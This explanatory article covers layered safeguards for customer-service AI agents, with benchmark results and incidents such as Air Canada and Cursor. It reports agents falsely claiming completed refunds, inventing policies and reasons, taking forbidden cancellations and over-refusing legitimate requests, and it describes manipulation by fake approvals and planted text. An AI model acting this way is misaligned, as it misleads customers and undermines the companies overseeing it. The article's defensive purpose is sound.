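# Layered safeguards for customer-service AI agents: scope limits, grounded facts, a second-model reviewer and human escalation

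## What a customer-service agent does, how it goes wrong and which layers guard it

A customer-service AI agent is a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) that a company has connected to its chat window or support inbox and to its own software. It can look up a booking, change an order or pay out a refund, whereas older website chatbots could only answer questions. Language models make mistakes, usually in the same confident prose as their correct answers, so companies add safeguards. They write instructions that limit what the agent may discuss, give it facts from company records, use program code to block certain actions, have a second model check the first one's work, and keep human employees ready to take over.

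Each of these safeguards is a layer that can stop, change or redirect what the agent says or does. Several layers can be safer than one because one may catch what another lets through. This only works if the layers fail on different cases, and they may not when the agent and the model checking it are the same model or closely related models.

### One message, from arrival to reply

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test environment that gives a good public view of how customer-service agents work. Built at Sierra, a company that makes such agents, it simulates an airline and a shop. In every conversation, the airline agent's model reads a system prompt, the company's standing instructions, before it reads anything the customer writes. Here the system prompt contains the whole policy, the airline's written rules on bookings, changes, bags and refunds.

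When a customer's message arrives, the model processes the system prompt and the conversation so far, then produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to the company's software. If it produces a tool call, the software runs the request and adds the result to the conversation, and the model runs again with that result included. A one-sentence message can trigger several of these rounds before the customer sees a reply.

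Some tools only look up information, such as reservations or flights. Six of the airline tools change records by making a booking, cancelling it, changing its flights, bags or passengers, or sending a travel certificate. Another transfers the customer to a human. The policy requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it.

The airline's software enforces only part of the policy. If the agent tries to charge a card that is missing from the customer's profile, the software returns an error. The software doesn't check the cancellation rules, and the policy text warns the agent of this. If an agent misreads those rules and requests a cancellation they don't allow, the software will still process it.

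Suppose a passenger writes that their father died last night, that they cannot make Thursday's flight, and that they want a refund. They bought an economy ticket three weeks ago, without insurance. Under the airline policy in Yao and colleagues' benchmark, an economy passenger can cancel within 24 hours of booking, if the airline has cancelled the flight, or if they have insurance and are cancelling for health or weather reasons. None of these conditions applies, so the ticket is non-refundable. Suppose the airline also has a rule, absent from the benchmark, that only human employees may make an exception after a death in the family. It is then fairly clear that the agent should read the reservation, decline the refund, promise nothing, and pass the passenger to an employee who can decide.

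### Four kinds of failure

The agent can go off topic. For example, if the passenger mentions the father's estate, the agent might start giving advice on inheritance law in the airline's name.

The agent can state a false policy or fact, for instance that bereaved passengers may claim money back after the travel date. A common false claim is that the agent has completed an action, such as a refund, that the records do not show. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked for such claims in 9,876 simulated conversations from eight model families. They appeared in 45% of the failed airline conversations and 47% of the failed retail ones, but in only about 6% of all conversations. Advani classified the closing messages by matching phrases, and human readers agreed with the classification in 91.5% of a 200-conversation sample. The claims appeared in only 3% of failed telecom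 conversations, where the simulated customer could check the phone to see whether the fix had worked.

The agent can take a forbidden action, in this case cancelling the ticket and issuing a refund against the policy. Yao and colleagues read 36 failed retail conversations by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and attributed a quarter of the failures to wrong decisions of this general type, where the agent had misunderstood or forgotten a rule. More than half came from wrong details in a tool call or wrong information given to the customer.

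The agent can also keep a customer from reaching a person who could help. For example, it might decline a refund five times, politely and correctly, without mentioning that an employee could make an exception. An accuracy check would find nothing wrong, because everything the agent said was true and it changed no records.

These four do not cover every failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also lists unfinished transactions and misread intentions among the typical failures in customer service, and in 19% of the failures that Yao and colleagues read, the agent had only partly carried out the request. These failures occur mostly because the agent lacks skill. A safeguard may detect that a request is incomplete, but the agent or a person still has to finish it.

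### Air Canada and Cursor

The two best-known public cases both involve false statements of policy. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced bereavement fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". Air Canada refused bereavement requests after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct rule. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a little over C$1,600 and applied for the reduced fare within the week. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the fault for correction, but the two sides could not settle.

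In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. This requires a claimant to show a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, for which the airline was responsible. The correct information was on a page one click away, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages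 and the rest interest and fees.

Moffatt had also phoned Air Canada on the first day, and by Moffatt's account a representative quoted a fare of roughly C$380 per flight. Rivers had no evidence that the representative had told Moffatt whether a claim after travel was possible. Moffatt seems to have still held the false belief after speaking to a person.

The case is weaker evidence about language models than people often assume, because Rivers recorded that Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) presents the bad advice as a model filling a gap in its knowledge. That may be right, but nothing in the decision supports it, and an employee could instead have typed the wrong rule into a script.

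The Cursor incident leaves less doubt. In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a coding assistant from the startup Anysphere, were logged out whenever they switched between devices. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reported that those who wrote to support got an email from "Sam" saying the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the email as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sam was a bot, and the policy did not exist. The story spread on Hacker News and Reddit, and users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Co-founder Michael Truell then apologised for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and said the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts.

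Both chatbots caused harm through what they said, without changing any customer's record, so program code that checks requests to the refund software would not have stopped them.

### Who answers for the chatbot's words

Lawyers who have written about Moffatt mostly accept the result but differ on how much legal weight to give it. Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), considered it an incremental development of the law, which had previously dealt with companies' liability for pre-programmed tools. Business Law Today concludes that companies remain liable for their AI tools, but acknowledges that the tribunal is not a court. The legal academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis and expected many similar cases to follow.

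PYMNTS goes much further, claiming that courts, regulators and insurers now agree that a company is responsible for its model's output. This seems too strong, because the only ruling it cites is Moffatt. Moffatt also leaves open whether a clear contract term, properly put in evidence, would have changed the outcome. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never filed the relevant part, and Rivers rejected the defence for lack of proof.

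A legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries articles by law firms, is more useful to someone designing a system. According to the analysis, a chatbot with no authority to change a contract can still mislead a customer, even if its statement does not bind the company. Much then depends on how far the company has invited customers to rely on what it tells them. A company invites little reliance with a public page that gives office hours, but a lot with a chatbot inside a logged-in account that greets customers by name and gives them a payment deadline. A disclaimer is one fact among others, and it counts for less where the company has made human help hard to reach.

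The same analysis points to a failure that involves no false statement. A bank customer types that a transfer was not theirs, and the chatbot replies courteously but doesn't pass the message on. Under Regulation E, the American rule on electronic transfers, a qualifying notice of an error requires the bank to follow set procedures, even if the notice is oral. Whether a chat message qualifies depends on its content, the channel and the bank's disclosures. Regulation Z, which covers credit billing errors, generally requires written notice to a designated address within 60 days. A customer could miss that deadline if a chatbot wrongly tells them a dispute is open.

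A company should therefore expect to be held responsible for what its agent says, much as it is for what its web pages say. The tribunal in Moffatt applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation and relied on almost no doctrine about AI.

### The layers and their two kinds of error

| Layer | What it reads | What it can stop | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limit: a rule in the system prompt on subjects and promises | The instructions and the conversation | Off-topic answers, unauthorised promises | The agent itself |
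| Grounding: basing statements on retrieved documents and records | Policy pages, the customer's records | False statements about rules, prices or bookings | The agent, working from the retrieved text |
| Rule check: code that allows or refuses a tool call | The tool call and the records it concerns | Forbidden changes to records | Ordinary program code |
| Reviewer: a second model call that judges a reply or action before it takes effect | The proposal, the policy and usually the conversation | False statements and forbidden actions | A language model |
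| Escalation: passing a conversation or decision to an employee | The conversation, plus whatever the employee looks up | Wrong refusals, mistakes in cases the rules did not foresee | A person, once the case gets there |

A language model makes the decision in three of these five rows, and in a fourth it may decide whether the case reaches a person. Only the rule check works without a language model, and it does not cover promises the agent makes in plain text.

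Every layer makes two kinds of error. A miss is a mistake by the agent that the layer lets through, and the miss rate is the share of the agent's mistakes that it lets through. A false block is a correct reply or action that the layer stops. Approving our passenger's refund would be a miss. But if the passenger had booked less than 24 hours ago, the policy would allow the refund, and stopping it because the ticket looks non-refundable would be a false block.

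As an agent improves, a larger share of its reviewer's interventions are mistakes, even if the reviewer's error rates stay the same. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 replies and gets 50 of them wrong. The reviewer stops 40 of the 50, a miss rate of 20%, and also stops 2% of the 950 correct replies, which is 19. About a third of its 59 interventions are then mistakes. If a better agent gets only 10 of 1,000 replies wrong, the same reviewer stops 8 of them and about 20 correct ones, so most of its interventions are mistakes. A company that improves its agent may therefore have to loosen its layers, or at least reassess them.

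A stricter layer usually lets through fewer actions that should be refused but blocks more that should be allowed. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tests for both errors by splitting 50 simulated airline tasks into 24 where the agent should refuse and 26 where it should carry out a change. In one comparison, code checks raised an agent's reliable refusals from 23 to 24, which would look like an improvement on its own, but cut its reliable completions from 13 to 5.

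### τ²-bench and PASS^4

Those tasks come from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the standard test in this field, which builds on the original by Yao and colleagues. It has 50 airline, 115 retail and 114 telecom tasks, and each setting has its own written policy, database and tools. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. In telecom, the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode, and the agent has to talk the customer through using them.

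Scoring for the airline and retail tasks relies mainly on the records. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one a correct agent would have left, and it may also check that the agent told the customer certain facts. This is quick and leaves little room for opinion, but it can miss how the agent reached the result. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the policy by processing a return without asking for confirmation and still pass. The scoring can also miss what the agent promises. If our passenger's booking should stay unchanged, an agent that repeats Air Canada's bad advice still leaves the database correct, and it passes unless the task includes a check on the wording.

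Each customer gets one conversation, and a company wants the same request to end the same way every time. An average success rate doesn't show how consistent an agent is. PASS^4 measures consistency as the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly in all four attempts.

An agent that attempts ten tasks four times each might get five tasks right every time, four tasks right three times out of four, and one task never. It would succeed in 32 of 40 attempts, an average of 80%, but solve only five tasks on all four attempts, so its PASS^4 would be 50%. An agent that always solved eight tasks and never solved the other two would score 80% on both measures. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every attempt at every task would have an expected PASS^4 of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. This is the lowest expected score for that average, because the mean of the fourth powers of the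 tasks' success probabilities cannot be lower than the fourth power of their mean. The gap between the two measures shows how much of the failure is erratic.

For more than four attempts per task, Yao and colleagues use a general formula. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the task contributes C(c, k) / C(n, k) to PASS^k, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. Six successes in eight attempts contribute 15/70 to PASS^4, or about 0.21. Programmers often report pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That measure suits a coder who can run tests and discard the failed attempts, but a customer can't do this.

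The benchmark has faults of its own. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task in which a customer cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708 but failed the task because the answer key listed $1,628, which included the cancelled trips. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks for similar reasons. Sierra included corrections to the older tasks in the successor release, *τ³-Bench*, which Victor Barres says came out in March 2026.

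In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated the tasks into Japanese and found remaining problems. They judged about 10% of the airline and retail tasks invalid. They also found that the scoring program dropped attempts in which the model kept returning nothing or a malformed tool call. One small model left half of its airline attempts empty and still scored 93.3%. Its score fell to 28.7% when they counted those attempts as failures. The correction was small for strong models.

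Faulty tasks also distort PASS^4 more than they distort the average. In some, the customer's script does not specify which payment card to use, so the agent has to guess. With two cards, a flawless agent passes such a task half the time, so its expected score on that task is 50% on average and about 6% on PASS^4.

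## Scope limits in the system prompt

The simplest layer to add is a scope limit, which takes only a few paragraphs in the system prompt. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote such prompts for 21 imaginary assistants in *OffTopicEval*, which provides a useful pattern. Each prompt covers the assistant's role, what it may do, what it must not do, how to handle attempts to talk it out of its rules, a fixed sentence for declining, and some sample answers. The bank assistant may explain how to activate a card but must not give investment advice or ask for a PIN.

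A company also has to decide when the agent should hand over to a person. A short version for the airline could read:

> Help customers with bookings, changes, cancellations, bags and refunds on our flights. Do not give legal, medical or financial advice. Offer a refund, waiver or compensation only where the policy below allows it. Say that a refund has gone through only after the refund tool confirms it. Never suggest that an exception is likely. Say in one sentence what you cannot help with, then return to the customer's booking. If only part of a message is off topic, answer the rest. Transfer the customer to an employee if they report a death in the family, ask for an exception, or ask for a person. Do not predict what the employee will decide.

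With these instructions, the agent should briefly refuse if the passenger whose father died asks about the estate, and transfer them for the refund. The paragraph on promises is probably more useful than the one on subjects. Air Canada's chatbot was discussing air fares and Cursor's was discussing logins, so a rule on subjects alone would not have prevented either failure.

### Why the model can ignore it

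The agent's model receives the company's rules, the customer's messages and the results of tool calls as one sequence of text. Markers show where each part came from, but the model generates its reply from the whole sequence. Nothing in this process blocks a reply that breaks a rule. A scope limit therefore lacks the enforcement of a web form that accepts only dates and rejects anything else, however the customer words it.

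The software also cannot simply separate instructions from information beforehand. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that a message is not inherently one or the other. A forwarded email containing the words "please cancel both tickets" is information if the passenger wants a summary, but may be a request if they want the agent to deal with the email.

Model developers therefore train their models to rank instructions by source, an approach called the instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the order OpenAI uses: the model provider's rules come first, then those of the developer who builds the application, then the user's requests, then text returned by tools. The airline is the developer here, and the passenger is the user.

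Their definition is precise. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that would satisfy source i. Going down the ranking, the model should narrow the set at each step:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some reply is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Suppose the airline forbids legal advice. If the passenger asks for a reply in French, the agent can follow both instructions, so it should answer in French without giving legal advice. If the passenger asks how to contest a will, the agent can't follow both, so the airline's rule takes priority. But if the airline never wrote a rule on legal advice, there is no conflict for the ranking to resolve, and the agent should answer the question about the will.

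It also doesn't settle conflicts within the company's own prompt. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), current methods rank a message by its role label, and the set of labels is fixed during training. If an airline put "Be generous to bereaved customers" and "never waive a fare rule" in the same prompt, both would have the same rank, so rank wouldn't determine which one the model should follow.

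### Training a model to rank its sources

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to follow this ranking more reliably. They began with simple tasks, each with a high-ranking instruction (such as to avoid mentioning competitors), a gap for a conflicting message, and a short program to check the answer. A second model wrote the conflicting message, tried it on the model in training, and revised it several times using the results. The model in training then answered the final version repeatedly, the program scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made the successful behaviour more likely.

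A model could do well on many of these tasks by refusing everything, so the researchers included harmless requests worded to look forbidden and counted refusing these as a failure.

After the training, average compliance across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. In conflicts between developer and user, the case closest to a customer-service agent, it rose from 83% to 95%. Against people who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The training had modest drawbacks, as the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66% and a measure of user preference also fell. Refusals of harmless requests hardly changed on a test from outside the training set.

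A developer measured these gains on its own model, partly with internal tests, but they are large enough to take seriously. The model still gets one in twenty conflicts between developer and user instructions wrong. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes how this can happen when the user's request carries more weight inside the model than the system prompt that should override it.

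### How well models stay on their subject

Independent tests suggest that keeping to a subject is one of the easier rules for a model to follow. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on requests that conflicted with the system prompt. The models obeyed the system prompt in 84.6% of cases on average, but in 93.8% when the rule concerned permitted topics or opinions, and in 97.1% when it confined them to certain topics. They obeyed a ban on all tool calls in only 53.2% of cases, and a requirement to include specified details from a record in 68.7%.

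The choice of model still matters. On topics and opinions, Grok 4.20 complied 98.9% of the time and Qwen 3 235B only 72.6%.

Firmer wording helped too. When the prompt only stated a rule and the user directly asked the model to break it, average compliance across all types of rule was 78.3%. It rose to 93.2% when the prompt also covered some ways around the rule and told the model to ignore attempts to override it. Adding a scripted refusal lowered the score to 85.0%, but that test also required the model to give the scripted refusal, so some of the drop may come from models that declined in their own words, which most companies wouldn't mind.

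A company also needs to know how many legitimate requests the agent refuses. Lei and colleagues measured refusals by giving each of their 21 assistants legitimate questions, exam questions from unrelated subjects, and the same exam questions rewritten to resemble routine work for that assistant. The table shows some of the English results.

| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
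|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best of them already did well. The smaller and cheaper models, which a company might prefer for a busy chat service, often failed badly in one direction or the other.

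Lei and colleagues combine the results into one score, the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average of the two refusal rates. GPT-4o mini scores 77 and Claude 3.5 Haiku scores 60. I would not choose an agent by this score, because how much each rate matters depends heavily on the traffic.

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 messages are plainly off topic. At the rates in the table, GPT-4o mini would turn away about 345 customers with proper questions, while Claude 3.5 Haiku would turn away one and answer about 18 of the off-topic messages. Most airlines would prefer the second outcome, even though Claude 3.5 Haiku has the lower score.

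The test questions also differ from what customers ask. Few airline passengers, for example, would ask a virology exam question. A question about a dead father's estate is closer to the airline's business and probably harder to classify.

### What changes the result

Lei and colleagues wrote prompts with eight headed sections and tested the effect of adding them one at a time. With only the opening section, Llama-3.3 refused 18% of plain off-topic questions. Adding the role and the list of allowed behaviour made little difference, but the list of forbidden behaviour raised the refusal rate to 33%. The section on resisting manipulation raised it to 73%, and the fixed sentence for declining raised it to 85%. Adding the examples and closing summary lowered it to 71%.

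Lei and colleagues conclude that longer prompts barely affect legitimate requests. That holds for Llama-3.3, but Mistral's acceptance rate of these requests fell from 91% to 72% over the same eight steps. A company should therefore test both legitimate and out-of-scope requests whenever it lengthens its prompt.

The scope limit's position also matters, because it may be far back in the context by the time the model replies, while the customer's message is the most recent text. Lei and colleagues tried adding a reminder after each message to go back to the system prompt. Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions rose from 4% to 85%, and it still accepted almost as many legitimate ones. GPT-5's refusals rose from 63% to 73%. But the same reminder cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of legitimate questions from 97% to 57%, so it isn't a safe default.

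Answering one off-topic question can also make a model more likely to answer another. In another experiment, Lei and colleagues first gave a human-resources assistant a disguised question that they knew the model would answer, then asked a plain off-topic one. Llama-3.3's refusals of plain questions fell from 99.6% to 53%. Mistral still refused nearly all of these, but its refusals of disguised questions fell from 93% to 29%. This may happen because the model's own off-topic answer is now part of the text it works from. Tests with a single customer message, including those by McCauley and colleagues, cannot detect this effect.

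### Screening messages before the agent sees them

A topic classifier is a separate program, often another language model, that labels each customer message as on or off topic before the agent receives it. If a message is labeled off topic, ordinary code sends the customer a fixed reply and the agent never processes the request. The classifier can still be wrong, but the agent cannot override it.

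Mozilla.ai's tutorial *Customer Service Policy Guardrail* builds a check of this type for an online shop and applies it to the agent's replies as well. The company writes a policy in plain language, and a model checks each text against it. The tutorial recommends that the policy be specific about what to allow as well as what to reject, give examples, describe behaviour instead of listing keywords, and stay under 500 words.

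*Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval* (Gao, Cumming and colleagues, 2026) compared safety instructions in the prompt with a separate screen, using an assistant that finds satellite images. Another model tried over several turns to push the assistant off topic or make it send bad requests to the image service. The safety instructions made these attempts less successful, though a few still worked completely. The separate screen stopped them all. This was a preliminary experiment with lightweight models, and the result means little without knowing how often the screen blocks legitimate requests.

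A classifier that reads one message at a time can wrongly block valid messages because it lacks context. "Yes, the second one" is a good answer to a question about flights but means nothing alone. If our passenger asks about a refund and the estate in the same message, the classifier has to pass or block all of it, whereas the agent can answer one part and decline the other. Screening incoming messages also doesn't stop the agent from making false promises. Moffatt's question about bereavement fares was on topic, so any sensible classifier would have let it through.

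A classifier is most useful for messages that are clearly unrelated to the business, and it should see the last few turns as well as the new message. Finer distinctions are better left to the agent's own instructions.

### Olive and the extension cord

In early 2026, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths complained that the chain's assistant, Olive, had started talking about its mother. One customer gave a date of birth and was told that Olive's mother was born in the same year. Woolworths had announced an upgrade to Google's Gemini models that January, according to CX Today's *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses*, so it was natural to suspect the new model. Inside Retail treats the episode as evidence that guardrails do not fully prevent off-topic output.

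However, Woolworths said in a statement quoted in RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) that an employee had written the birthday lines several years earlier and that the company had now removed them. Uri Gal, writing in the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026), thinks a birthdate probably triggered an old decision tree. This may not explain every complaint, since one customer reported that Olive claimed to be a real person and recalled its mother's angry voice. But if old software supplied the lines, stricter instructions to the new model would not have removed them. A company that adds a model to an existing chatbot also has to check the old scripts.

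Gal's other example is a clearer case of a chatbot going off topic. In January 2024, a customer of the British delivery firm DPD could not get help with a missing parcel, so he asked the firm's chatbot to write a poem criticising the company, and then to swear. It did both, and DPD disabled it.

The assistant at Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, stayed on its subject and still gave unsafe advice. Internet Retailing reports that a customer in Queensland asked how to replace the plug on an extension cord, and the assistant gave six steps. In Queensland, only a licensed electrician may legally do this work. The *DDIY campaign comms kit* (2024) from the state's regulator, the Electrical Safety Office, had given this job as an example of work to leave to an electrician. Bunnings' own community website also listed it as work that customers should not do themselves.

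A hardware shop's assistant is meant to help with repairs, so neither a general rule on subjects nor a topic classifier would have stopped that answer. Bunnings needed a specific rule about electrical work that the assistant would apply according to where the customer lived. The company said it was strengthening its safeguards.

### When the whole policy is in the prompt

An airline's policy consists largely of rules like this, which cover on-topic requests and depend on the customer's circumstances. The airline tasks in τ²-bench test how well an agent follows such rules when they appear only in the system prompt. Kang and colleagues ran three agents with no other safeguard and counted the tasks that each completed correctly in all four attempts.

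| Agent | All 50 tasks (PASS^4) | 24 tasks that require refusal | 26 tasks that require action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 18 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 23 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 18 | 6 |

All three were much better at refusing than at acting. Refusal tasks are easier to pass because the correct result is usually an unchanged database. An agent that refused every request could score up to 48%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and slightly more than GPT 5.4. The overall score is therefore hard to interpret without separate scores for refusal and action tasks.

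Even so, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each failed six of the 24 refusal tasks at least once in four attempts, although they had been given the rules. The smaller GPT 5.4-mini reliably passed only nine of the refusal tasks and one of the 26 action tasks. The failures on action tasks are harder to interpret because an agent can fail by breaking a rule, choosing the wrong flight or not finishing the task.

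GPT 5.4 did better in the retail setting, with a PASS^4 of 60%, but scored only 19% in telecom. The low telecom score probably reflects trouble guiding customers through repairs more than a failure to follow policy. The newest of these models date from March 2026, and later ones may do better.

Kang and colleagues also tested false claims by customers. GPT 5.4 still reliably refused 18 of the 24 requests when customers claimed a supervisor's approval, and 17 when they claimed to have already passed an identity check. Misleading text planted in the records the agent looked up reduced the number to 16. These changes are small, and the agent's ordinary mistakes caused more failures than the manipulation did.

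The agents also often skipped steps that the policy required. On the action tasks, GPT 5.4 made 34% of its changes to records without first doing a required lookup, compared with 19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent that cancels a booking without reading it may still get the right result, but it has relied on what the customer said, or on a guess, for facts that the airline had on file.

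## Facts from company records and rule checks in code

Grounding reduces this guesswork by giving the model the relevant policy text and the customer's record before it replies, though the model may still use them incorrectly. When a request would change a record, a company can also have ordinary code refuse it if the records don't support it.

### From policy page to reply

Suppose the airline's policy runs to hundreds of pages, and the company doesn't want to pay for the model to process all of them with every message. The company first splits the policy into passages of a few paragraphs each. A program called an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When our passenger writes that their father has died and asks for a refund, the software converts the message in the same way and returns the passages with the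 closest numbers. One of those passages should contain the cancellation rules.

The agent then needs the booking to apply those rules. It calls a tool, and the database returns a record of an economy ticket, bought three weeks ago without insurance, for a flight that is still operating. The model writes its reply from this record and the policy passage. Otherwise, it would have to rely on the passenger for the purchase date and on cancellation rules learned in training, which might be another airline's.

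This can go wrong in four ways. First, the search may return the wrong passage, because it ranks passages by similarity and the most similar may not apply. For example, a message about a death in the family closely resembles a page on reduced fares for people flying to a funeral, but the rule our passenger needs may be on a cancellations page that never mentions death.

The passage may also be out of date. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a company's internal documents may contain old instructions that conflict with current policy. An old cancellations page and its replacement have nearly the same wording, so a similarity search can't identify the current one. A company can store start and end dates with each passage and filter by them. Deleting every old version could be a mistake, because a ticket bought before a rule change may still fall under the old rule.

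An agent may have the right passage and still apply it wrongly. The agents that failed refusal tasks in τ²-bench had the whole policy in their prompt, so search did not cause their failures. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests retrieval and application separately. In one scenario, a customer turns down an extension and asks for a refund, and the policy tells the agent to offer a credit once before paying. Agents in all three set-ups retrieved the policy in all 30 attempts, so any agent that paid the refund without first offering a credit already had the rule.

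Finally, the model may add a claim that neither source contains, such as "you will hear from us within 48 hours". Cursor's support bot did more damage when it invented a login policy.

### Checking a reply against its sources

A support check splits a draft reply into claims and looks for evidence for each. Suppose the agent drafts this for our passenger: "Your ticket is non-refundable, because you bought it three weeks ago without insurance. You can still apply for a refund within 90 days of the flight. I have passed your case to a colleague."

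| Claim | Where to look | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bought three weeks ago, without insurance | The reservation | Supported |
| Non-refundable | The cancellation rules and the reservation | Supported |
| Refund possible within 90 days of the flight | The cancellation rules | No support |
| Case passed to a colleague | The log of tool calls | Supported only if the transfer succeeded |

Once software has picked the claims out of the reply, ordinary code can check the first and last, because it only has to compare a date or find an entry in a log. The same method would catch many of the false claims of completed refunds that Advani counted. Checking the other two usually requires a language model, or a smaller model trained for the purpose, to judge whether the text supports the sentence.

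A support check can catch added claims and some misapplied rules, but it is much weaker against a bad source. If the search returned an old page with a 90-day rule, the false claim would pass. A wrong purchase date in the database would also cause errors in the agent's answer, the support check and any code that reads the same record.

The checker also needs all the information the agent had. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for policy violations in conversations where code had already approved every tool call. The model flagged 97 calls in one set of runs, and 22 of those flags depended on facts in the company's systems that the model did not have. For example, it flagged agents for switching on roaming for customers whose lines were abroad. The model was judging actions, but a support check without the customer's record would flag a true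 statement for the same reason.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a checker finds rare errors. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, had two models judge whether agents' answers revealed protected information. The judges agreed on 94.5% of answers overall, but their agreement was 96.9% on finding no disclosure and only 73.3% on finding one. A company should therefore test its support check separately on replies with known errors and on correct replies, to measure how often it misses errors and how often it blocks correct replies.

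### Stopping a tool call

An agent's actions are easier to check than its sentences because a tool call consists of a tool's name and a few arguments in a fixed format. A rule check sits between the agent and the company's software. It holds each call, looks up the relevant records, and compares them with the rules. It then either forwards the call or returns a refusal to the model as the call's result.

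For cancellations under the airline policy in τ²-bench, a simplified check could look like this:

```
before cancel_reservation(id) runs:
    r = read_reservation(id)            # from the database, not the chat
    if r.owner != signed_in_customer:   refuse "not this customer's booking"
    if r.cabin == business:             allow
    if now - r.booked_at <= 24 hours:   allow
    if airline_cancelled_a_flight(r):   allow
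    if r.insured:                       allow    # reason not on record
    refuse "no ground to cancel; offer a transfer to an employee"
```

Our passenger's booking fails every test that could allow the cancellation, so the code reaches the last line and refuses it. The result is the same even if the passenger has persuaded the model that a supervisor approved the refund, or the model has misread the policy, because the code reads only the booking number, the signed-in customer and the database. This protection depends on accurate records and on every route to the refund software passing through the check.

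The insurance line is too generous because it can't limit cancellations to health or weather reasons. The benchmark's cancellation tool takes only a booking number. The airline could add a field for the reason, but the agent would fill it in. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) found in *MENTOR* that agents booking business trips often invented an "urgent reason" and then tried to book business class. A rule check is strongest when the facts it depends on come from a system the agent can't write to.

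### Turning a written policy into code

Language models can do much of the work of drafting rules like these from the policy. ToolGuard (Zwerdling et al., 2025) generates a Python function for each tool from the policy document. According to *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a language model writes examples of calls that follow or break the policy, and ToolGuard turns them into tests and regenerates the function until the tests pass. The finished function runs before each call to its tool and doesn't use a language model.

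These tests are based on examples, so if the model misreads a rule when writing both the examples and the function, the function will pass and still be wrong. Zwerdling and colleagues therefore also scored the code on 61 hand-written tests. In later experiments by Kang and colleagues, ToolGuard blocked more calls than a model reviewer did, including legitimate ones.

Yu and colleagues, who work at the company Corners, measured how often a model drafts faulty rules. The model extracted 79 candidate rules from the airline policy and 53 from the retail policy. About 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules named real tools but could not work as written. One turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a ban on all tools until the customer had been identified. The ban covered the two lookup tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have proceeded. Another rule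 required the customer's approval before the agent could check a flight's status.

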